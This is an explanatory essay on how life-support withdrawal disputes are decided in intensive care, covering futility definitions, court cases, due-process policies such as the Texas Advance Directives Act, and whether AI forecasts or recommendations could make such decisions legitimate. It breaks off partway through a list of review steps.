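# Can Fair Procedures Legitimise AI Decisions to Stop or Continue Treatment?

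## What is decided when life support is stopped, and why do people disagree?

Intensive care units keep people alive with machines and drugs that take over from failing organs. Many patients who die there do so after someone decides to stop or limit that support. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* covers 748 people who had made decisions for a critically ill patient. A third of the patients died in intensive care, and 92% of those deaths followed a limit on life support. Doctors and families often make such decisions together. When they can't agree, some hospitals use a procedure, such as committee review, to determine who may decide and how. Researchers now propose using artificial intelligence (AI) in these disputes.

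Mr Doyle, an invented patient, is 71. His heart stopped at home, paramedics took a long time to restart it, and his brain went short of oxygen. Three weeks later he lies unconscious in intensive care. A ventilator breathes for him and a dialysis machine does the work of his kidneys. His doctors think he has about a 2% chance of ever becoming aware of his surroundings, and that even then he would need full-time nursing for the rest of his life. They want to take him off the ventilator, but his daughter Ruth wants them to continue treatment. The unit is full, and a woman with severe pneumonia is waiting in the emergency department for a bed.

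Both machines are life-sustaining treatment, meaning treatment without which doctors expect the patient to die soon. The American Medical Association (AMA) once used a more specific definition. The AMA Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs' *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions on Care* (2013) defines it as treatment that prolongs life "without reversing the underlying medical condition". This fits Mr Doyle's ventilator well, since it keeps oxygen in his blood but does not repair his brain.

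Switching off a machine that is already running counts as withdrawing treatment. Leaving it running, but agreeing not to restart Mr Doyle's heart if it stops again or not to add anything new, counts as withholding treatment. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* makes a similar distinction. Under the AMA Code of Medical Ethics' *5.3 Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2022), the two may differ emotionally but do not differ ethically. Most doctors seem to agree. In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, a survey about critically ill children, 89% of respondents saw no ethical difference. Even so, according to the Brazilian review *Palliative care in the intensive care unit*, reluctance to stop treatment that has already begun remains a significant cause of excessive treatment in that country's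 units. Withdrawal ends only one treatment, and Mr Doyle would still receive nursing care and drugs for pain and breathlessness until he died.

### Who speaks for the patient

Mr Doyle cannot decide for himself, so a surrogate must decide for him. *2.1.2 Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity* (2022), another opinion in the AMA's code, gives that role to the person the patient chose in advance, for example through a durable power of attorney for health care. If the patient chose nobody, the role goes to a relative or someone else close to the patient, as local law allows. Mr Doyle chose nobody, so the role falls to Ruth.

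He had no advance directive, a document that names a surrogate or gives instructions (often called a living will) for a time when the patient can no longer give them. This is common, and only 40% of the patients in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* had one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual order of priority, which is to follow a directive if there is one. Without one, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means working out what the patient would have chosen. Only if that is impossible should the surrogate turn to his best interests, meaning what would be good for him in general: how much pain the treatment causes, how much it could help, what impairments it would leave, and what his life would be like for him.

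Ruth remembers her father saying, after visiting a neighbour in a nursing home, that he would rather be dead. She also remembers that he went to church every Sunday and believed that nobody may choose when a person dies. She has to reach one answer using both memories.

Surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would want. To test their accuracy, researchers give imagined scenarios to patients who can still answer, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, put the failure rate in this literature at between a third and a half. They also write that surrogates do no better than chance, but for a yes-or-no choice, chance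 means being wrong half the time, which matches only the top of their range. Roughly 30% of patients also change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict.

As a middle course, Ruth and the doctors could agree to a time-limited trial, in which treatment continues for a set period and everyone then reassesses it against agreed signs of progress. Mr Doyle might stay on the ventilator for ten more days, after which the doctors would remove it unless he had begun to follow a simple command such as "squeeze my hand". The AMA Code of Medical Ethics advises doctors to raise this option before treatment starts, and to confirm then that they may withdraw treatment if it fails. *Admission to intensive care* gives a medical reason for waiting, which is that forecasts become steadier as doctors watch how a patient responds. Waiting also gives the family time to take in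 what has happened.

### What Ruth and the doctors might be disagreeing about

Families and physicians may disagree because they expect different outcomes. *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis in Patients With Severe Brain Injury* (Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues, 2021) measured this gap at a hospital in the north-western United States. A family member and the attending physician separately estimated how likely the patient was to regain independence within about six months. For 118 of 193 patients (61%), the two estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points, and in most of those cases the family member was more hopeful.

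The family members' guesses at the doctor's forecast are the most useful part of the study because they help separate misunderstanding from disagreement. Among the 173 who guessed, the average forecast of their own was 54%, the average guess at the doctor's was 42%, and the doctors' actual average was 33%. About 9 points of the 21-point gap came from families misreading the doctor. The other 12 came from families who knew the doctor was more pessimistic but disagreed. They cited God, the patient's strength, the good that hope might do, and how uncertain everything was. Physicians tended to rate these family members as having misunderstood.

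Better communication can reduce surrogates' misunderstanding of a patient's chances, though perhaps only when the misunderstanding is large. Across 137 family meetings, *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU* found that good communication was linked to less misunderstanding among surrogates who were badly mistaken at the start, but not among surrogates overall.

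More data could in principle settle what remains of a dispute about the forecast, though not necessarily in the doctors' favour. Kiker and colleagues did not establish whose predictions were more accurate. Douglas, Daly and Lipson (2017), in *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care*, found that both doctors and families in three intensive care units expected fewer deaths than occurred. After brain injury, however, doctors seem to be too pessimistic. *Burying our mistakes* cites evidence of this, and adds that doctors' own beliefs about what makes a life worth living influence what they tell families. The data are also limited, because when a patient dies after life support is withdrawn, no one can tell from the record whether that patient would otherwise have recovered.

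Now suppose Ruth accepts the 2%. She may still think the chance worth taking when the alternative is certain death, or think that her father's life has worth even if he never wakes. The doctors may think it wrong to put him through months of tubes and infections for so little. This is a value disagreement, a disagreement about what is worth pursuing that remains when both sides agree on the facts. Treatment may be called futile because it cannot achieve its aim or because its result is not worth pursuing. The Japanese survey *Can physicians’ judgments of futility be accepted by patients?* asked doctors and laypeople for the chance of survival below which treatment becomes futile. Doctors' answers ranged from 0 to 80% and laypeople's from 0 to 95%. The median was 10% in both groups, so the disagreement is not mainly between doctors and laypeople. About four in ten doctors and a third of laypeople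 named no figure.

Survival without awareness is harder still, because the best-interests standard requires a judgement about the patient's interests and there is little to base it on. In a 1991 report, included as background in the AMA Code of Medical Ethics, the association's ethics council wrote that a permanently unconscious patient feels neither pleasure nor pain, and so seems to have little interest in living or dying. Some commentators conclude that such a patient should be kept alive, since a medical advance might one day restore consciousness. The council replied that such advances rarely come without earlier signs in the scientific literature, and that a patient may have an interest in how others will remember him. It cited a poll in which 85% of people would not want artificial feeding if they became permanently unconscious. It concluded that a surrogate who asks to stop is being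 reasonable, but that the figure does not justify stopping for every such patient. The poll is now very old, and even a new one could not show whether a particular patient, such as Mr Doyle, belongs to the other 15%.

Evidence bears on one part of the value dispute, because what the patient would have wanted is a fact that a letter, for example, could establish. But such evidence can't settle how small a chance of recovery is too small, or whether doctors must carry out wishes they think harmful. Time alone doesn't resolve these disagreements either. When Douglas and colleagues asked how much weight to give survival as against quality of life, doctors and families disagreed in 36% of cases at enrolment and in 55% fifteen days later. Some of that rise may reflect which patients were still in the study. Even so, it is a reason not to expect too much of a time-limited trial of treatment, which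 can make the prognosis more certain without resolving the disagreement about goals.

The woman in the emergency department gives the doctors another reason to stop, unrelated to whether the ventilator is good for Mr Doyle. They can test whether it is influencing them by asking if they would still want to stop if the next bed were empty. Prince and colleagues cite research in which doctors told patients that treatment was futile when the real reason was its cost or the resources it used. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri (2016), in *Medical futility and its challenges*, record the related fear that hospitals will call useful treatment futile to save money. Data could show how much the woman would gain from the bed and how soon another will come free, but not how to weigh her better prospects against the claim of a man who is already in it. Ruth has no special authority on that question, since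 her standing rests on knowing her father.

### Correct, legitimate and accepted

Professional rules do not settle these disputes. Under the AMA Code of Medical Ethics, doctors need not provide treatment that they cannot reasonably expect to bring the intended clinical benefit or achieve "agreed-on goals for care", but this is little help when the goals themselves are disputed. *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015), written for five professional societies in intensive care and chest medicine, reserves the word "futile" for treatment that cannot do its physiological job. Mr Doyle's ventilator does its job, so under this definition it is potentially inappropriate treatment: it has some chance of the effect the family wants, but clinicians think competing ethical considerations justify withholding it. If discussion does not resolve the dispute,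 the statement recommends a fair process that includes review within the hospital, a search for another institution willing to treat, and the opportunity for outside review. *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU* (Marshall and Korzick, 2025) reports that the Society of Critical Care Medicine also suggests hospitals adopt policies for these conflicts, though it rates the evidence as low certainty.

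A process that cannot make people agree might still lead to decisions that are correct, legitimate or accepted. A decision is correct if it is the one that ought to be made, given the facts and the values that should govern it. It is legitimate if the people bound by it have reason to respect it even if they think it is wrong, though philosophers disagree about what supplies that reason. People's willingness to accept a decision is its perceived legitimacy, which surveys and experiments measure.

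A decision can be right without being legitimate. Suppose that one of the doctors, tired of arguing, switches off the ventilator at night without telling Ruth. A month later she finds a letter in which her father begs never to be kept alive unconscious. The doctor did what Mr Doyle wanted, and on most views the right thing, but had no authority to do it alone and in secret. Ruth has good reason to reject how it was done.

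Suppose instead that the hospital gave Ruth notice, heard her out, brought in an outside reviewer and looked for another hospital before it stopped treatment, but the letter shows that he wanted treatment no matter what. The hospital was wrong about him, but Ruth may still have had reason to respect the decision on the day, whether or not she did. Or suppose that she agreed at once because a doctor she trusted lied and told her there was no chance at all. She would have fully accepted the decision, but it would not have been legitimate. Acceptance is much the easiest of these to measure, so people may be tempted to use it as a proxy for the others.

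### Where an AI system could come in

An AI system could supply a forecast. Trained on the records of earlier patients, it might put Mr Doyle's chance of regaining awareness at 3%, and Ruth and the doctors would then debate what to do. It could also make a recommendation, such as withdrawing treatment from any patient whose chance is below 5%. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and people disagree widely about how small a chance of regaining awareness justifies stopping treatment. Or the system could make the decision itself, so that treatment ends when a patient's chance falls below the threshold unless a person intervenes.

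Prince and colleagues want AI used only as an aid. They think machine learning can sharpen a prognosis but cannot determine what chance of benefit is ethically acceptable, and that doctors or courts must keep the final responsibility. They also discuss a hypothetical tool, trained on a patient's own data, that would predict what he would have chosen. Because it would forecast his values rather than his prognosis, it could contradict Ruth on the one matter on which she is supposed to be the authority. They accept that respect for autonomy may rule out such a tool if patients would rather have their relatives decide, even knowing that relatives are less accurate.

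The roles are harder to separate in practice. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may be tempted to defer to the system, and if hurried staff always follow its recommendation, the recommendation is effectively the decision. The same can happen when an insurer uses software to judge when to stop paying for a patient's care. Decisions about Mr Doyle's ventilator and the insurer's payments are both stop-or-continue decisions, meaning decisions to end, limit or carry on an intervention already under way, or payment for it.

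Can a fair procedure make a decision about life support legitimate when the people bound by it disagree about values, and more facts would not settle the disagreement? Can the same safeguards make the decision legitimate when an AI system forecasts the outcome, recommends what to do or makes the decision itself?

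## Why did medicine fail to agree on a definition of futile treatment?

Hospitals turned to procedures after doctors and ethicists had spent about a decade, from the late 1980s, trying to define futile treatment and failed to agree. With an agreed definition, Mr Doyle's doctors could have refused Ruth on technical grounds, as a doctor refuses antibiotics for a cold, and nobody would have had to weigh her values against theirs.

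The problem was fairly new. In the best-known case of the 1970s, a young woman named Karen Ann Quinlan became permanently unconscious in 1975. Her family wanted to stop treatment, but her doctor did not, convinced that her ventilator was doing her good. Her father won the power to decide, as Georgetown University ethicists Robert Veatch and Carol Mason Spicer recount in an essay in *The Case of Helga Wanglie*, the Center for Practical Bioethics' collection about a later dispute. Once patients and families had broad rights to refuse treatment, the argument moved to whether they could also demand it. Truog (2009), in *Medical Futility*, sums up the debate as a dispute about power, over who can insist on treatment and who can refuse it.

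### Three definitions

Treatment is physiologically futile when it cannot have its intended effect on the body. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri give the example of ordinary resuscitation after the heart muscle has ruptured. Chest compressions cannot circulate blood through a torn heart, whatever anyone thinks of the patient's life. This definition is too narrow, since it excludes any machine that works, including Mr Doyle's ventilator. Veatch and Spicer argue that in virtually every dispute over supposedly futile care, both sides agree on what the treatment will do but disagree about whether that effect is worth having.

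A quantitative definition also counts treatment as futile when success is possible but very unlikely. Intensive care for an elderly patient with end-stage liver disease and several failing organs might qualify. But someone has to choose a cut-off, and Prince and colleagues call figures such as 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% arbitrary. They also point out that a patient who will otherwise certainly die may reasonably want to take a very small chance.

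On a qualitative definition, treatment can work and still be futile because the result is not worth having. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery for a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient, which may clear the blockage but will not make the patient any more aware. But people disagree about which results are worth having, even in extreme cases. The Japanese survey *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?* described a brain-dead 21-year-old with kidney failure, whose parents understood his condition but still wanted him to have dialysis. About 43% of laypeople and 24% of doctors thought he should have it. Those figures may be higher than they would be elsewhere, since Japan had recently debated whether brain death is death.

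### A hundred failures in a row

The most cited definition, according to Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri, combines a quantitative test with a qualitative one. Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed it in 1990. Under the quantitative test, doctors should regard a treatment as futile if they conclude that it has been useless "in the last 100 cases". They may rely on their own experience, their colleagues' experience or published data. Under the qualitative test, a treatment is futile if it merely preserves permanent unconsciousness or cannot end the patient's dependence on intensive medical care. Schneiderman and his colleagues argue that an effect on part of the body is a benefit only if the patient can appreciate it. On this view, a ventilator does not benefit a permanently unconscious patient, even though it affects the patient's lungs.

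If Mr Doyle will never wake, his ventilator fails the qualitative test. But his doctors give him a 2% chance of waking, so they would first have to decide that 2% is small enough to ignore, which brings them back to the quantitative test.

A treatment that has failed 100 times in a row could still work 1% or 2% of the time. Suppose it works in a proportion *p* of cases, and that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance of 100 consecutive failures is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 37% if the treatment works 1% of the time, 13% if it works 2% of the time, and just under 5% if it works 3% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, statisticians rule out only success rates that would make such a run less than 5% likely, so a hundred failures rule out a true success rate above about 3%.

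When a treatment has failed in every case, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate. Ruling out a success rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 consecutive failures (exactly 299), and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri describe quantitative futility as a chance of success below 1%, which 100 consecutive failures cannot establish.

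The test can also give different results for the same patient by chance. Suppose many hospitals each review their last 100 patients like Mr Doyle, and the true chance of recovery is 2% at all of them. About 13% of the hospitals would find no recoveries and could call his ventilator futile, while the other 87% would find at least one and could not.

It is also unclear which patients count as similar to Mr Doyle. A hospital could find 100 people who remained unconscious after their hearts stopped, but many would be younger, have healthy kidneys, or have waited less time for the paramedics. If it looked only for close matches, it might find six. Doctors who rely on memory may recall some patients more readily than others. The records also include patients who died because someone had already stopped their treatment.

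Better data could reduce most of these problems, but even if doctors knew the true chance was exactly 3%, someone would still have to decide whether 3% is too low. Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen accepted that their number depended on values, but hoped that reasonable people could agree on it. The Japanese survey gives little support to that hope. Of the 235 doctors who named a threshold, about two thirds put it at 10% or higher, so they would call a treatment with a 3% chance futile. Of the 756 laypeople who named one, about one in six put it at zero, which implies that no chance is too small. The question was about treatment in general, though, and people might answer differently if they knew that the alternative was death.

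Defenders of a threshold argue that the failures should be counted as well as the successes. If resuscitation works once in 100 attempts, 99 patients have their chests compressed, often with broken ribs, for the sake of one. This is a good argument when the patient can suffer, but it is weaker for Mr Doyle, who may feel nothing. It also does not settle where the threshold should be, because somebody still has to decide how many failures are acceptable for one success.

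### The value judgement inside the word

Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader made this central to their criticism of the concept in their 1992 article *The Problem with Futility*. In *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, a set of letters about the article, Solomon, Lewis and colleagues quote its main charge, that futility's "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled".

When a doctor tells Ruth that further treatment is futile, the doctor is making both a forecast that the chance of waking is 2% and a judgement that this chance is not worth pursuing. Medical training qualifies the doctor to make only the forecast. But because "futile" sounds like a medical finding, Ruth may not notice that there is a judgement to contest.

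In his later article, Truog borrows a phrase from the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who called these disputes arguments about "odds and ends", meaning what chance of success and what outcome would make treatment worthwhile. Doctors do not learn in medical school whether one chance in a thousand is worth taking. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman, whose essay also appears in the Center for Practical Bioethics collection, compares doctors to meteorologists, who may know that it will rain but have no special knowledge of which destinations are worth a long drive in the rain.

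Truog writes that futility disputes most often involve poor or marginalised families, who have often been denied useful care or believe that they have. These families have reason to suspect that a doctor who says "futile" means "not worth it for you". If calling treatment futile does involve a hidden judgement about what their relative's life is worth, they are partly right, even when the doctor means well.

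The AMA's ethics council accepted much of this in *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care* (1996). The council acknowledged that it had not directly defined futility and said the term's meaning "inherently involves a value judgment".

Defenders of the concept replied that a profession has to set some limits. James Drane and John Coulehan, in the same collection as Ackerman, argue that patients have a right to refuse treatment and to choose among medically justifiable options, but not to demand whatever they like. Nearly everything doctors do involves values, including relieving pain and declining to cause harm for no good reason, so a decision can't be rejected just because it involves a value. Michael Rie, an intensive care doctor, adds that doctors are moral agents too. If patients may withdraw their consent to treatment, he thinks doctors should have some comparable freedom to stop treatment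 they cannot provide in good conscience.

The critics accept part of this. Veatch and Spicer agree that a surgeon may refuse to amputate a healthy limb, and that society may refuse to pay for treatment that most people think worthless. They suggest that insurers ask their members whether they want to pay for long-term life support for permanently unconscious patients, and they expect most would say no. But they reject letting the doctor at the bedside set the limit, because the state gives doctors a monopoly over the machines that keep people alive. They think that if people had to agree to this monopoly before knowing whether they would want life support that most others consider pointless, they would insist that doctors provide it to the few who do. Veatch and Spicer would require this only when the doctor is already treating the patient and is competent to provide the treatment, no willing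 colleague can take over, the funding is fair, and the treatment will predictably prolong life.

Each side is partly right. Doctors must sometimes refuse to provide treatment, and Veatch and Spicer accept this. But if a refusal depends on a value, medical expertise alone cannot justify imposing it on someone who rejects that value. Drane and Coulehan seem to recognise this problem, since they suggest that an ethics committee review a doctor's judgement when someone doubts it. Even their defence of the concept of futility therefore relies partly on a procedure.

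### Two cases in court

Helga Wanglie was 86 when she slipped at home in Minneapolis in December 1989 and broke her hip. She developed breathing problems and went on a ventilator, but she was still conscious and could recognise her family. In May 1990 her heart stopped, and she suffered severe brain damage. Doctors at Hennepin County Medical Center later concluded that she was permanently unconscious and would never breathe without the ventilator, and they wanted to remove it. Her husband Oliver said that only God can take life, and the family hoped for a miracle.

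The case was an unusually clear disagreement about values, because the family did not dispute the diagnosis and neither money nor beds were at issue. The patient's bills reached about $800,000 over some seventeen months, but her insurer was willing to pay, and Veatch and Spicer report no shortage of beds.

In 1991 the hospital asked a court to appoint a professional conservator, an independent person who would decide about the ventilator instead of the family. Oliver Wanglie asked to be his wife's guardian. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Asks Court to OK Turning Off Respirator*, she had left no instructions about life support. Her family said she would never have wanted anything done to shorten her life, though one doctor suggested they had said so only after the hospital decided to go to court. The judge accepted the family's account and ruled that her husband was the proper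 person to decide. She died three days later, still receiving treatment.

The ruling settled who spoke for Helga Wanglie, but as Drane and Coulehan point out, the judge did not address whether doctors may refuse treatment they think has no benefit. The hospital had asked for a different surrogate, and a court can refuse that request without deciding what doctors owe the existing surrogate.

Baby K was born in Virginia in October 1992 with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain is missing. Her brain stem supported her reflexes, but she was permanently unconscious. Doctors put her on a ventilator at birth, partly to confirm the diagnosis, and then advised giving her only warmth, food and water. Her mother wanted the baby to have help breathing whenever she needed it. The Roanoke Times reported that the mother acted from a Christian belief that all life should be protected. The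 hospital tried to transfer the baby, but every hospital in the area with a paediatric intensive care unit refused. She moved to a nursing home and returned to the hospital three times because she was struggling to breathe.

The hospital asked the federal courts to declare that it need not put Baby K on a ventilator again. Her father and her court-appointed guardian sided with the hospital. It lost in the trial court and then, by two votes to one, on appeal. The deciding law was the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act, which Congress had passed to stop hospitals from turning away emergency patients who could not pay. Judge Wilkins (1994), writing for the majority in *In the Matter of Baby "K"*, reasoned that a baby who cannot breathe has an emergency medical condition, which the Act requires hospitals to stabilise unless they arrange a proper transfer. He found no exception in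 the Act for treatment that doctors consider inappropriate. Virginia law might let doctors refuse such treatment, but federal law overrode it where the two conflicted.

Much of the judges' disagreement was about which condition was the emergency. The hospital said it was anencephaly, for which the usual care is warmth, food and water, but the majority said it was the failure to breathe, for which the usual care is a ventilator. In his dissent, Judge Sprouse agreed with the hospital and argued that Congress had never meant the Act to govern decisions between families and doctors about a dying child.

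Wilkins wrote that it was not the court's role to decide whether the treatment was morally or ethically proper, and told the hospital to take its policy concerns to Congress. The court also did not decide what Virginia law and other federal laws would require, including the disability laws the trial judge had partly relied on. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study* on Baby K.

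Both patients met the 1990 definition, since a ventilator could do no more than preserve permanent unconsciousness. But neither court ruled on whether the treatment was futile. One court asked who should speak for the patient, and the other asked what a statute required. The cases therefore gave little support to a hospital that wanted to rely on the definition, although neither court had rejected it.

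### Why the search lost ground

*The Rise and Fall of the Futility Movement* (Helft, Siegler and Lantos, 2000) describes a campaign, begun around 1987, to persuade society that doctors could use clinical judgement or statistical skill to determine when treatment is futile. The number of articles on the subject peaked at 134 in 1995 and fell to 31 by 1999. This decline alone does not prove that the idea failed, because authors may have continued the argument under other names, such as "inappropriate" treatment.

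Helft and colleagues give better reasons for the failure. They divide the campaign's work into four efforts: defining futility, settling it with data, balancing the autonomy of doctors against that of patients, and designing a process for resolving disputes. People could not agree on a definition because they disagreed about which outcomes are worth having. Data could improve forecasts but could not determine how unlikely success must be before treatment counts as futile. Appeals to autonomy provided no agreed way to rank a patient's claim against a doctor's. Only the work on a process could proceed without agreement on values, since people may accept a way of deciding while still disagreeing about the answer. Helft and colleagues conclude that a doctor who judges treatment futile should treat that judgment as a reason to start a difficult conversation, not as permission to stop treatment.

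Some laws still limit treatment by a standard. *Chapter 5.C*, legal teaching material from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, describes the case of Elizabeth Alexander, who had advanced pancreatic cancer and had asked in writing for every measure that might prolong her life. Her doctors judged resuscitation futile and did not attempt it when her heart stopped. In 2018 a California appeals court refused to hold them liable, citing a statute that lets doctors decline care that is "medically ineffective" or contrary to generally accepted standards. So a court may uphold a professional limit when legislators have written one into law. Vaguer wording is more open to challenge. In 2020 a Texas appeals court objected that the phrase "medically inappropriate" supplied no objective standard for deciding that death was a patient's best option.

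*The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* reports that clinicians treating patients with severe injuries still use numerical thresholds, such as a 90% or 95% likelihood of death. These are far looser than the 1990 test, since a patient who meets them may still have a 5% or 10% chance of living. The article notes that ethicists would reserve "futile" for the rare cases in which treatment cannot achieve its intended result.

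Only that narrow sense survived, and the five professional societies adopted a version of it in their 2015 statement. It still requires some judgement, because someone must decide how much evidence is enough to say that a treatment cannot work. But Veatch and Spicer, who give doctors little authority over values, are willing to presume that doctors are right about the science. If Mr Doyle's heart muscle tore tomorrow, his doctors could decline to give him chest compressions, and Ruth would have little ground for complaint.

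## How does a due-process futility policy work?

A due-process futility policy sets the steps by which a hospital decides a dispute about stopping treatment, without defining futility. Ruth and the doctors do not have to agree on whether a 2% chance of waking is worth pursuing. If they still disagree after going through the steps, the policy gives someone the authority to decide.

*Health Care Ethics USA*, a journal of the Catholic Health Association, credits a group of Houston hospitals with the first such policy. In 1993 most of the city's major hospitals sent representatives to a task force, which wrote a nine-step procedure. Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody described it in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1996. Pope explains in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* that the members thought a common policy would be easier to defend,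 ethically and legally, than policies each hospital adopted alone. The common policy may also have made it harder for families to transfer a patient, since hospitals that agree on how to refuse treatment may be reluctant to accept each other's patients.

The policy had no legal force. A family could still sue a doctor who had followed all nine steps, and Pope cites the view that this threat would make most doctors give in to even the most inappropriate requests.

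### The medical association's seven steps

The AMA's Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs (CEJA) recommended a similar process in 1996 and published a revised version in March 1999. The council had considered letting each community or hospital rule out certain treatments in advance. That would give people some say, but somebody would have to decide which community counts and what to do about members who disagree.

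CEJA defended its process by comparing it to a trial. A court can't perfectly reconstruct what happened, so society accepts the outcome of a fair hearing as the best available. CEJA thought hospitals could treat disputes about futility the same way. The comparison is imperfect. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a fair trial makes the right verdict more likely. It is less clear that there is a right answer about whether a 2% chance is worth pursuing, or that a committee is better placed than Ruth to find it.

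In the first of the seven steps, patient and doctor discuss the patient's values, ideally before a critical illness. Mr Doyle's heart stopped without warning, so the process would start at the bedside, where Ruth and the doctors would try to decide together. If they failed, a consultant or patient representative would help them talk. An ethics committee would then review the dispute, and CEJA wanted the family to have a full voice in that review, for example through a lay member or a full hearing. If the committee supported Ruth, the hospital could move her father to another doctor on its staff. If it supported the doctors, the hospital could help her look for another institution, and the doctors could stop treatment only if none would take him.

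Ruth therefore needs only one willing hospital to get what she wants. CEJA wrote that the doctors' view may decide the matter only if "all available physicians in all institutions share this perspective". In principle, the profession as a whole sets the limit, not any single doctor or committee. Veatch and Spicer took the opposite view and would require the doctor to continue treatment when no colleague will take over.

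The American Medical Association's *5.5 Medically Ineffective Interventions* (2022) keeps most of this process. It also tells doctors to respect the patient's right to appeal if the committee rules against the request, but does not specify who should hear the appeal. CEJA admitted in 1999 that the legal consequences of stopping treatment were uncertain, which left doctors with the same worry as in Houston.

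### Mr Doyle in Texas

Texas removed that worry by writing the process into law. Legislators passed a bill in 1997 that largely incorporated the Houston procedure, but Governor George W. Bush vetoed it, objecting that it would let doctors deny life-sustaining treatment to patients who wanted it. At least 24 organisations, including the Texas Hospital Association and the anti-abortion group Texas Right to Life, then negotiated a compromise that gave families ten days to find another provider. Bush signed the Texas Advance Directives Act in June 1999, although Pope thinks nothing in the final version reduced the risks that had worried Bush.

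The negotiators did not agree on what futility means. Tom Mayo, a law professor who helped draft the Act, said in Relias Media's *New Texas law simplifies end-of-life care planning* that individual doctors and ethics committees would have to struggle with the question. In the same article, Robert Fine, a doctor who also worked on the Act, described its mechanism as essentially the AMA's process.

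If Mr Doyle were in a Texas hospital under the original rules, the process would begin when his attending physician refused to follow Ruth's decision and referred the dispute to the hospital's ethics or medical committee. The Act did not require an attempt at mediation first. Most doctors do try it, but the chairs of several Texas committees told Pope that some go straight to the formal process.

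The hospital would then have to give Ruth at least 48 hours' notice of the committee's meeting. Under a 2003 amendment, she would also receive a written statement of her rights and a state list of providers and groups that might help with a transfer. In December 2016 the list had three health care providers, four law firms and two advocacy groups.

Ruth would have the right to attend the meeting. Her father's physician could not sit on the committee, but the Act had almost no other rules about its membership, so everyone on it could work for the hospital. The Act also did not specify whether Ruth could bring a lawyer or a priest, or question the doctors. According to Pope, the doctors usually present their case first, the family replies, and the committee then deliberates in private.

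The committee would have to give Ruth a written explanation of its decision, though the Act set no minimum length or level of detail. If it agreed with her, the physician would have to continue treatment while trying to find a doctor willing to carry out her wishes. If it agreed with the physician, the ten days would start when she received the explanation. Hospital staff would help Ruth look for another doctor, ward or institution, but her father would have to pay for the transfer.

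The ventilator and the dialysis would continue during the review and the ten days. If nobody agreed to take Mr Doyle by then, the doctors could stop both, and those who had followed the steps would be immune from civil and criminal liability. This could all happen within two weeks. If the hospital notified Ruth on 1 March, then held the meeting and gave her the decision on 3 March, the doctors could switch off the ventilator on 14 March. If Mr Doyle went to a nursing home and returned to the hospital within six months no better, the doctors could skip the process, provided his physician and a doctor from the committee confirmed that the earlier decision still applied.

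Without the immunity, continuing treatment was nearly always the legally safer choice, whatever the doctor thought of the treatment. The immunity let doctors stop without fearing a lawsuit, but only if they went through the committee, so it gave them a reason to use the procedure as well as a way to end the dispute.

A failed search for a transfer is weak evidence that the committee was right, though defenders of the Act treat it as confirmation. Another hospital may refuse because its unit is full, or because it trusts the first committee and does not look closely at the patient. Pope reports that few hospitals will accept a patient once another hospital's committee has ruled against treatment, so ten refusals may reflect one committee's judgement rather than ten independent ones. Groups that help families with transfers also say they can find places, but not in ten days.

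Ruth could ask a court for more time. A judge could extend the ten days only if there was a reasonable expectation that a willing doctor or hospital would be found during the extension. This provision did not let the judge decide whether the committee had been right about Mr Doyle. Suppose Ruth found a letter in which her father asked for treatment no matter what. The letter would matter a great deal in deciding whether the doctors should stop, but it would not show that another hospital would take him. Going to court could still gain her time, because families usually began by asking for a temporary order that kept treatment going, and a hearing normally followed within 14 days.

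Pope concluded in 2016 that the Act was far more efficient than fair. A Texas appeals court found in 2020 that the process had not given one family enough protection. In 2023, legislators lengthened both the notice period and the time allowed to search for a transfer.

### The five societies' version

The 2015 statement by five professional societies keeps the hospital committee but adds more checks. In it, Bosslet and colleagues reserve the full process for disputes that a narrower rule cannot settle. The American Thoracic Society's *Managing Requests for Inappropriate Therapies*, a short guide to the statement, sets out the steps doctors should follow, in order, to classify a request.

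Doctors first check whether the treatment is futile in the narrow, physiological sense. If it is, they should not provide it. The American Thoracic Society gives the example of antifungal drugs for a heart attack. Next they check whether a law, court ruling or public policy already governs the request. Some treatments are legally proscribed, meaning the rules forbid them, as when a family asks a doctor to bypass the system for allocating donor organs. Others are legally discretionary, meaning the rules let doctors refuse. Elizabeth Alexander's resuscitation in California is probably an example.

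Ruth's request is neither futile nor covered by such a rule in most places, so it goes through the full process. This has seven steps:

1. The doctors bring in experts in communication or ethics, who keep trying to negotiate an agreement throughout.
2. Ruth receives written notice of the process, with its steps and timetable.
3. Another doctor gives a second opinion on both the prognosis and the judgement that treatment is inappropriate.
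4. A hospital committee drawn from several disciplines reviews the case.
5. If the committee agrees with the doctors, they offer to help Ruth find another institution.
6. If no institution will take her father, they tell her that she has the right to take the case to an independent appeals body.
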